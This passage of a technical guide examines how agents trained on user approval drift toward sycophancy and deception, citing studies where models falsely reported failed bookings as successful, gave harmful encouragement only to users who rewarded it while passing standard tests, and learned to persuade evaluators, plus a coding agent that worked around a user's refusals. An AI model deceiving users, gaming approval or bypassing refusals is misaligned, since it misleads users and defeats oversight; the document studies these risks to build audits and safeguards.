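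The decision to release the model matters just as much to anyone building an agent. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the users' response. The trial used much the same kind of evidence as the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

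OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. It also added sycophancy tests to the process. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to change its core training techniques.

### Experiments on models trained for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval can produce deception. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained small language models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, a user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the failure. The assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or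 to talk the user out of the trip.

The researchers also tested simulated conversations about personal problems in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A learner trained on many people's approval logs could similarly identify the users who approve without reading, and its average results might look fine.

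Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. In another test, a second language model removed harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking, which the second model was less likely to catch. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the study shows what such feedback can teach a model but not how often real users give it.

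In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), human evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long story or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF training, they approved the model's answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and its programs 14 points more often, although correctness barely improved. They also approved wrong answers about 24 points more often and wrong programs about 18 points more often.

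Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since found serious faults in that experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model didn't see the story at all. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only learn to sound right. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

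Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with human judges. Even so, their result greatly weakens Wen and colleagues' study as evidence about ordinary training. It also suggests that when neither the agent nor the person judging it has the relevant facts, the easiest way for an agent trained on an approval log to win more approvals is to become more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products.

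*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training raised error rates by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The researchers trained for warmth directly, not for approval. But Meta's chatbots became warmer when trained on heart reactions, so a builder shouldn't assume that a friendlier assistant is otherwise unchanged.

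There is strong evidence of mild drift in real products, such as models saying goodbye, flattering users and avoiding edits. The evidence that approval training teaches a model to lie about its actions comes mainly from simulations.

### When to expect drift

Approval often tracks quality. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that programmers tended to accept suggestions that resembled the code they eventually wrote. Accepting a suggestion puts it into the file, which may explain part of this resemblance. But programmers would be unlikely to keep accepting useless suggestions, and most of the improvement in an early round of training may well be genuine.

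An agent can drift towards easily approved proposals only if it can change a feature that raises approval more than it raises endorsement or value. A user may approve more on Fridays, but an agent that can't choose the day can't benefit from this. If an agent can choose the size, wording, timing or number of its proposals, training will probably shift whichever of these has the largest effect on approval. For example, maintainers merge agents' documentation changes far more often than their performance fixes, so an agent that picked its own tasks could raise its merge rate by writing documentation.

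Before training, a builder can check whether the approval predictor favours features that make proposals easy to approve. The current agent generates several hundred proposals without showing them to the user, and the predictor scores them. If the top tenth are shorter, vaguer or more enthusiastic than the rest, training will push the agent towards those features. The builder can then give the user all the facts and ask them to judge a few proposals from the top of the ranking and a few from the middle. If the user endorses both groups equally often, the feature wins approvals without making the proposals better.

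Later consequences can limit drift if the user notices them and the learner is told about them. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark is to game, because they are trying to get something done. This is plausible for a code edit that breaks a program within minutes. It is less plausible for an email that offends a supplier, because the user may never connect the loss of a discount with the message they approved.

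How often an agent is retrained also matters. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that coding agents still mostly learn from user feedback offline, after developers extract it from old logs for the next round of training. A builder who retrains twice a year has time to examine each version, but one who retrains every five hours completes 100 rounds in three weeks. Over that many rounds, a small advantage for easily approved proposals can build up.

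### Remedies for each kind of drift

No single change to the reward deals with every kind of drift, and each remedy can cause a problem of its own.

| How approval rises | Remedy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user reads less | Reward what the user later keeps or endorses | Users overlook some bad actions |
| Proposals get smaller | Weight approvals by the value of the action | The agent pads its work |
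| The agent stays silent | Charge for useful actions it withheld | The log seldom shows what these were |
| Failures leave the data | Keep every failure and score it | Some expiries aren't the agent's fault |
| Wording gets more persuasive | Limit the training and check facts separately | The agent also improves less |

Later outcomes are useful for training because users can carelessly approve actions that turn out badly. For a reversible action, the assistant could receive most of its reward a week later, if the user hasn't undone it. But a late reward makes it harder to tell which step led to the result. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor found that one faulty tool call among hundreds hardly affected the final reward, so it added feedback at the faulty step.

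Weighting by value requires a measure of value, and a learner can exploit that measure too. When GitHub trained a completion model with reinforcement learning, an early version wrote longer completions with too many comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Devin's *The Golden Metrics* proposes measuring characters of code per opportunity, which accounts for suggestions the tool withheld and how much code each acceptance adds. For an assistant, an estimate of minutes saved would be better than a word count, as long as software other than the agent calculates it.

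A charge for withheld actions makes silence less attractive. Let V be the reward for an approval, C the cost of a rejection and M the charge for withholding an action the user wanted. Proposing is better than silence if

pV − (1 − p)C > −pM, which means p > C / (C + V + M).

With Cursor's simplified values and no penalty M for missing a wanted action, the threshold is 0.25/1, or 25%. If M is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.25/1.5, or about 17%. Missed actions are hard to identify, however. If the user moves a dentist's appointment by hand after the assistant said nothing, the assistant clearly missed an opportunity. To find wanted actions the user never thought of, the builder has to make random proposals or ask hypothetical questions.

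Failures are easy to keep in the data when the fault is obvious, as with Composer's broken tool calls, but expired proposals are harder to handle. Counting them all as rejections would penalise good proposals that the user never saw. Asking the user about a sample of one in five expired proposals can solve this, if the reward or penalty for each answer is multiplied by five and the other expired proposals get zero. Provided the user answers these questions, a weak proposal then gets −0.4 on average whether it is sent at three in the morning or at noon, so the agent gains nothing by sending it when the user is unlikely to see it.

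Limits on training slow every kind of drift, including those the builder hasn't thought of. Han and colleagues chose between versions with different weights on love, and the version with the smaller weight avoided the repeated goodbyes. They also suggest rewarding love only when a response already scores well for helpfulness. Nie and colleagues use their predictors of user reactions only to help rank candidate examples for training. An assistant could likewise use predicted approval to choose among actions that have passed a separate check, so that a proposal's popularity can't make up for its harm.

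Hiding a feature from the reward model may not stop it from becoming more common. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, yet the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. An agent that sees its own past proposals could also copy their enthusiastic wording.

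*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, which labels each claim a user makes by its validity, its stakes and whether the question is open. A grader can then penalise a model for agreeing with a false claim but not for agreeing with a true one. An assistant needs a similar distinction, because a rule against pleasing the user would also discourage proposals the user has good reason to like.

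### What the bias corrections cannot repair

Corrections for order, exposure and missing answers estimate what the log would have shown if the user had seen and answered every proposal in it. They don't measure whether the user endorses what they approve. If the user would approve 92% of the bundled calendar changes because they seldom read them, the estimated approval rate is still 92%, even with perfect weighting.

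The builder can use the reading model to correct for this only if they know how closely the user reads each kind of proposal. Rearranging the model's formula gives g = 1 − (rejection rate)/a. Suppose the builder has measured only the average of a over the two kinds, which is 50%.

| Proposal | Rejected | True g | Estimated with a = 50% | Estimated with the right a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies | 9% | 90% | 82% | 90% |
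| Bundled changes | 8% | 60% | 84% | 60% |

With the average, the bundles still rank higher. Separate values give the right answers, but they can become outdated as the agent trains. An agent that learns to write longer and duller proposals lowers a, so last month's value would make the new proposals look better than they are. The builder therefore has to measure reading again after each round of training, with fresh test prompts or a new sample of re-judged approvals.

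Even with correct values, the estimates are least certain for the proposals that the user reads least. With 200 answers of each kind, the margin of error is about 4 points for the short replies and 19 for the bundles, because each rejected bundle represents five that the user would have rejected on reading. If the assistant tries 20 kinds of bundle, all with a true endorsement rate of 60%, the highest estimate will be about 78% by chance, and a learner that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick that kind. Ranking each kind by the low end of its range avoids this, because a kind that the user rarely reads can't rank high until there is much more evidence for it.

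## Testing learned preferences before the agent acts on them

Based on the weighted answers in the running log, we estimate that the user wants 80% of the assistant's proposals. Before the assistant acts on that estimate, the builder should run four checks. The first is to ask the user, which requires the fewest assumptions.

### A random audit

Each week, the assistant picks five recent proposals at random, whatever their outcome, and the user judges them again without time pressure. After 20 weeks, the builder has 100 careful judgements.

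| Outcome in the log | Proposals audited | Endorsed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 51 |
| Rejected | 10 | 1 |
| Expired | 30 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 64 |

The learner reached 80% by treating all 60 approvals as endorsements and assuming the user wanted 20 of the 30 expired proposals. The audit gives 64%, with a margin of error of about nine points, so the learner fails. The rows show that its estimate was too high because the user no longer stands by nine of the approvals and wanted fewer of the expired proposals than the learner assumed. An audit of approved proposals alone would have missed the error about expired ones.

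Learned preferences still need this check even if they accurately predict the user's past answers, because many of those answers may be mistakes. In the study by Wu and colleagues, only 18.7% of participants made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the data types they were asked about.

The user should judge each proposal twice, first with the facts available at the time and then with the result. The two judgements can differ greatly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found this in *RLHS*, where 200 people used a shopping chatbot to check whether products met a requirement such as 8K resolution. Half used a model trained on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and half used one trained on ratings the simulated customer gave after learning more about how the purchase turned out.

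| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Both models would have passed an audit that left out the results. The purchases were imaginary and the models small, so the size of the gap may not carry over to agents. One bad result may be bad luck, so the builder should look at the average drop between the two judgements. Rejected and expired proposals have no result, but the assistant can show what the user did instead, such as signing up for the webinar by hand.

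The audit screen should take its facts from the software's record of what happened. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 62.6% of respondents doubted whether agents did what they claimed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw action log. They also suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so the screen should hide the learner's prediction until the user has answered.

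### A held-out set of random proposals

The audit covers only actions the agent chose to propose. To test predictions about other actions, the agent has to propose some harmless ones at random, and the builder has to keep the user's responses to them out of the training data.

A random tenth of the ordinary log makes a poor test set because it has the same gaps as the other nine tenths. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) makes this point about recommenders, where an ordinary test set gives too much weight to popular items and active users. In the earlier example, the assistant made 720 proposals in 800 easy situations and 20 in 200 hard ones. If the learner is right about 95% of easy proposals and 50% of hard ones, it scores 94% on the ordinary log but 86% on a random sample of situations. A gap like this is a sign that the learner does poorly in situations the log underrepresents. Here,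 it does worse in the hard situations than if it always predicted a rejection, which would be right 70% of the time.

Random test sets are usually small. *KuaiRand* (2022), which introduced a dataset of randomly shown videos, reports that the random part of the Coat data has only 4,640 ratings. One user's 100 random proposals would include about 20 hard ones, and the margin of error for those 20 would be about 22 percentage points. The builder can pool data across users, or sample more hard situations and give them less weight afterwards.

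Where random proposals are impossible, *The Deconfounded Recommender* instead calculates the error for each item separately and averages across items. For the assistant, averaging the accuracies for the two kinds of action gives 72.5%. This keeps high accuracy on a common kind of action from masking low accuracy on another, though it doesn't estimate accuracy across all situations.

Ranking scores can mislead when the test includes only some of the possible actions. A popular score, Recall@5, is the share of all wanted items that a system places in its top five. If the assistant could take 1,000 actions and the test includes 20 of them, the learner only has to place the wanted actions in the top quarter of the test. It could do that well and still be poor at finding the best five of the 1,000. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) shows that such scores on random data can disagree with the scores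 on complete data, and questions earlier conclusions about which corrections work. The builder should have the learner rank all 1,000 actions and then count how many of the wanted actions in the test reach the overall top five. A test of 20 actions will rarely include any that do, so this method also needs data from many users.

### How far answer rates would have to differ

The third check is a sensitivity analysis, which finds how unusual the expired proposals would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the builder will expand the assistant's duties only if the user wants at least 75% of its proposals. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* describes a method called delta adjustment and applies it to missing HIV results in a health survey. For proposals with the same recorded facts, the analyst assumes that

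log-odds of approval if expired = log-odds of approval if answered + δ.

If δ is zero, the answers are missing at random. If the odds of an answer are R times as high for proposals the user would approve as for those they would reject, δ = −log R. The table applies this formula to the running log, treating all 1,000 proposals as one group.

| R | δ | Expired proposals the user would approve | All proposals the user would approve |
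|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | −1.1 | 67% | 80% |
| 6 | −1.8 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | −2.2 | 40% | 72% |

The decision changes when R passes 6. At that point, the user answers 80% of the proposals they would approve and 40% of those they would reject. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* calls finding this threshold a tipping-point analysis.

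A tipping point is hard to interpret until the analyst compares it with a plausible difference. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* makes this comparison using simulated patients. The treatment's benefit loses statistical significance if non-responders in the treatment group were about 4.7 points worse off than predicted, and disappears at 7.2 points. The known differences between responders and non-responders amounted to four to six points, so the paper classes the result as sensitive.

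The result for the running log is worse. Allowing for sampling error, the lower end of the estimate drops below 75% when R reaches about 4, and the follow-up sample of expired proposals put R at 9. The builder therefore shouldn't expand the assistant's duties on this evidence. If the tipping point had been an R of 50, expanding them would have been safe even without an exact value for R.

### A placebo check on list position

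Moving a proposal down a list doesn't change whether the user wants the action. So if position still predicts preference after the builder has corrected for it, the correction is wrong.

This holds only for proposals that the assistant placed at random. If it puts its best ideas first, position will predict preference even after a good correction. The builder should also avoid checking the same average used to calculate the weights. In the earlier example of trust in the top place, the weight of 2.8 came from comparing average approval in first and fifth place, so the corrected averages have to match, at 70%. Both kinds of action still fail the check when tested separately. In fifth place, calendar changes come out at 112% instead of 88%, and email drafts at 28% instead of 52%. The builder should therefore run the check separately for each kind of action, on later weeks of the log.

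Passing the check on one person's log is weak evidence. If each position has 200 proposals, and the approval rate is 60% in the first position and 24% in the fifth, the margin of error on the corrected difference is about 16 percentage points. The check also can't detect careless approvals that are equally common in every position.

### When to stop asking

Suppose the user has approved 200 proposals to archive a newsletter and rejected none. The builder wants to know whether the assistant can now archive newsletters without asking. Let q be the share of these proposals the user would object to on reading. In the simple model of reading, where a is the share they read,

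P(no rejections in 200) = (1 − aq)²⁰⁰.

The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. That happens when aq is 1.49%, so the limit is 1.49% divided by a.

| Share of prompts read (a) | Upper limit on objections (q) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 13.6% | 11% |
| 5% | 30% |

The last two rows use the share of Anthropic's testers who blocked a dangerous command, overall and after 50 or more prompts. The same 200 clicks are therefore consistent with the user objecting to at most one newsletter in 67 or to as many as one in three. At the 1.5% limit, acting without asking is better for the user if an unwanted change bothers them less than about 67 interruptions would, and at 11%, less than about nine would.

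Collecting more clicks is a slow way to lower the limit. If the user reads 13.6% of prompts, lowering it to 1.5% would take nearly 1,500 approvals without a rejection. If they never read newsletter prompts, no number of approvals would set a limit. But if they carefully review 27 randomly chosen newsletters and object to none, the limit is 10.5%, slightly lower than after the 200 clicks.

A user may approve every request to archive a newsletter and still want to be asked each time, so these approvals don't show that the assistant may act without asking. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4% refused blanket permission. It is better to ask the user for this permission once and clearly. The assistant could offer to archive newsletters the user hasn't opened for 30 days, explain that the user can restore any of them, and show five it would archive today, including the most doubtful.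 The choices might be "always", "only these senders" and "keep asking", with none selected in advance.

Asking users about a broad class of actions may settle very little. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 participants set standing rules for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 133 of 199. Including automatic decisions, 60% of the actions beyond the task went ahead, compared with 40% for people who set no rules and decided on each action individually. Some participants joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Still, setting rules didn't make people stricter.

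The users' choice of "ask" still applies despite the 133 approvals, but an assistant that counted clicks would override it within weeks. The builder should ask about narrow classes of actions, treat "keep asking" as a real answer, and audit a random sample of the actions the assistant then takes on its own. A user may also answer carelessly, so the permission should lapse after a few months unless the user renews it.

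### Signs of drift toward easy approvals

A learner that passes these tests may fail them later, because the agent and the user both change. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, and training on those approvals produces more of it. The warning signs they propose still need testing. The table lists several of them, with innocent explanations that the builder should rule out.

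| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Approval rises, but undos, edits and later complaints don't fall | The user has started checking finished work more closely |
| Proposals get smaller or less consequential | The user has delegated less important work |
| Reading time falls, even for complex proposals | The proposals have become clearer |
| The user disagrees less and asks fewer questions, even when more is at stake | The agent has improved |
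| The agent's wording gets more confident when the user seems tired | The agent writes differently about evening tasks |

For example, if approval rises from 86% to 95% because the assistant has improved, the user should undo a smaller share of its calendar changes. If they still undo 2.5%, as in the running log, the extra approvals probably have another cause.

The builder can separate changes in the agent from changes in the user by keeping an old version running. Suppose the user approved 86% of the agent's proposals in January, and the January version still makes a random 5% of the harmless proposals. By June, the user approves 93% of the old version's proposals and 95% of the current version's. Most of the rise from 86% to 95% therefore did not come from training. The user's needs may have changed, or the user may have stopped reading the proposals, and an audit can distinguish the two.

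Reading times are sensitive data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use these records to judge staff, and that a measure soon stops being a good one when people are rewarded for it. A builder could keep the individual times on the user's device and report only the trend.

### Asking first and correcting afterwards

An agent that asks about preferences directly has less to infer from clicks. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, PAHF, in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. Before acting on an ambiguous request, the agent searches its notes on the user. If they don't help, it asks a question and stores the answer. Then it acts, and if the user says the action was wrong, it adds a note or rewrites the old one. Each note is short plain text, such as a remark that the user prefers tea when sleepy.

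The researchers tested this on two sets of simulated tasks. In the first, a household robot had to fetch or put away the right object for each of 40 users, whose preferences depended on things like tiredness or the weather. In the second, an agent shopped for 20 users, choosing one of three products or none, and a single wrong feature could rule a product out. The agents learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. After the users' preferences changed, the agents learned again and took a second test. The table shows the share of test tasks they got right.

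| Agent | Robot, first test | Robot, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections afterwards only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the change, the robot that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. It treated its outdated notes as certain, so it stopped asking. Corrections solved this problem. Adding questions to corrections raised the final scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, but it prevented many mistakes while the agent was still learning. Preventing those mistakes matters much more for an email, which the agent can't take back, than for a drink, which the robot can replace.

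Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on mistakes. Let T be the number of tasks, γ the share that are ambiguous and K the number of times the user's preferences change. If the agent can ask n questions about each ambiguous task, each with m possible answers, the expected number of mistakes is at most

K + γT / mⁿ.

With 1,000 tasks, 20% of them ambiguous, three changes of preference and one question with four answers, the total is 3 + 200/4 = 53. A second question lowers it to about 16. Without corrections, an agent may repeat the same mistake for as long as it runs.

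The proof assumes that every answer is truthful, that each question rules out as much as possible, and that the user corrects the first mistake after every change. A real user may miss that mistake. If they catch one mistake in ten, the agent makes ten on average before it learns of each change. The simulated users always answered questions and corrected errors, and the agent could ask at most one question per task. The study also didn't test an agent that learned from approvals and rejections alone, so it doesn't measure how much better asking is than inferring. It does show that an agent needs a way to discover that a confident belief is out of date.

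### Changing preferences

Old approvals can mislead in the same way. If the user started a new job after the first 150 of the 200 newsletter approvals, only the last 50 show what they want now. The upper limit on objections then rises from 1.5% to 5.8% if they read everything, and from 11% to 43% if they read 13.6%.

How an agent stores preferences affects whether it notices when they change. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal agents, follows one simulated user who gives up spicy food and pork but still wants restaurants rated at least 4.3. When the agent kept a running summary, it crossed out the old tastes and kept the rating rule. When it instead searched past records for relevant entries, it did worse over the user's 20 tasks, mainly because it failed to retrieve the right facts it had stored. This is only one user, but a builder can run the same test by checking whether the learner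 still predicts the user's old answers after the user has said something different.

*HorizonBench* (2026) tests cases where an event implies a new preference before the user states it. For example, a user who has just had a baby may no longer want breakfast meetings. It would be better for the assistant to ask again and suspend any standing permissions the event might affect than to guess from the calendar, because a wrong guess about someone's family is unpleasant. The builder should also test each new version on the most recent weeks of the log, because a random split mixes old and new preferences.

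### Shared accounts

When two people share an account, the log may not match either person's preferences. If one partner gave all 200 newsletter approvals, the agent can't learn from them what the other partner wants, and that partner may read every issue.

The risk of treating one partner's preference as the other's depends on the kind of decision. Wu and colleagues found that participants were split almost evenly on sharing account credentials but nearly unanimous on sharing their music history. One partner's answer is therefore a fair guess at the other's for music, but close to useless for credentials. PAHF keeps each user's notes separate, which works only if the software can identify who is speaking.

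An approval log should record which profile or device each answer came from. If approval of the same kind of proposal is 95% on the phone and 60% on the tablet, the account may have two users, or one user who is more careful on the tablet. The assistant should ask which it is. Until it gets an answer, it shouldn't act without approval on anything where the two sets of answers differ. If there are two users, actions that affect both, such as moving a shared dinner, need approval from both.

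### Letting users correct what the agent inferred

Users can catch errors that all these tests miss if they can see what the agent believes. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record or audit log, and one interviewee wanted a permanent page showing which permissions were active. But 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, tiredness or too much information, so a page of the agent's beliefs should be short and list those with the largest consequences first. Each entry could give the belief, the evidence for it and what the agent does because of it, such as "Based on 200 approvals, I believe you don't need to see newsletters, so I archive them without asking."

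If a user deletes an entry but the 200 approvals stay in the training data, the learner will infer the same preference again the next night. The software has to store the correction as a rule that overrides the log. The assistant should also ask how broadly the correction applies, because "don't open my password file" is a narrower instruction than "don't do anything that needs my password." One interviewee refused several of a coding agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals.

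A learned preference that the user hasn't corrected is still unconfirmed, because the user may never have opened the page that lists it. The builder can ask the user about one or two randomly chosen preferences each month and count how many are wrong.

### What to report

Anyone deciding whether to trust a learner needs to know how its evidence was produced. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if human approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. It lists four kinds of evidence that approval works as a control: response times, edit and rejection rates, what the prompt displayed, and the quality of a sample of reviews. The list below adds the other facts a reader needs.

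| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Target | Approval, considered endorsement or outcome, and the decision it supports |
| Records | Numbers proposed, approved, edited, rejected and expired, and actions taken without asking |
| Source of answers | Person, standing rule or timeout, and how the log separates people who share an account |
| Prompt | What the user could see of the action and its consequences, the deadline and the default |
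| Attention | Response times, edit and rejection rates, and test prompts caught |
| Selection | How the agent chose its proposals, with probabilities, and what it never proposes |
| Corrections | Weights used, the largest weight and the equivalent number of equally weighted answers |
| Audit | Number reviewed, and endorsement before and after seeing results |
| Random test set | Size, and accuracy for each kind of action beside that of always giving the commoner answer |
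| Sensitivity | Bounds, tipping point and the difference found by asking again |
| Placebo check | Effect of position after correction, for each kind of action, with its margin of error |
| Acting alone | Which actions, how the user agreed, and the upper limit on objections with the reading rate it assumes |
| Drift | Approval beside undos, complaints, proposal size and reading time, for each version |
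| Changing preferences | Age of the evidence, and when permissions lapse |
| User control | Where users see the agent's beliefs, how many they corrected and what a correction changes |
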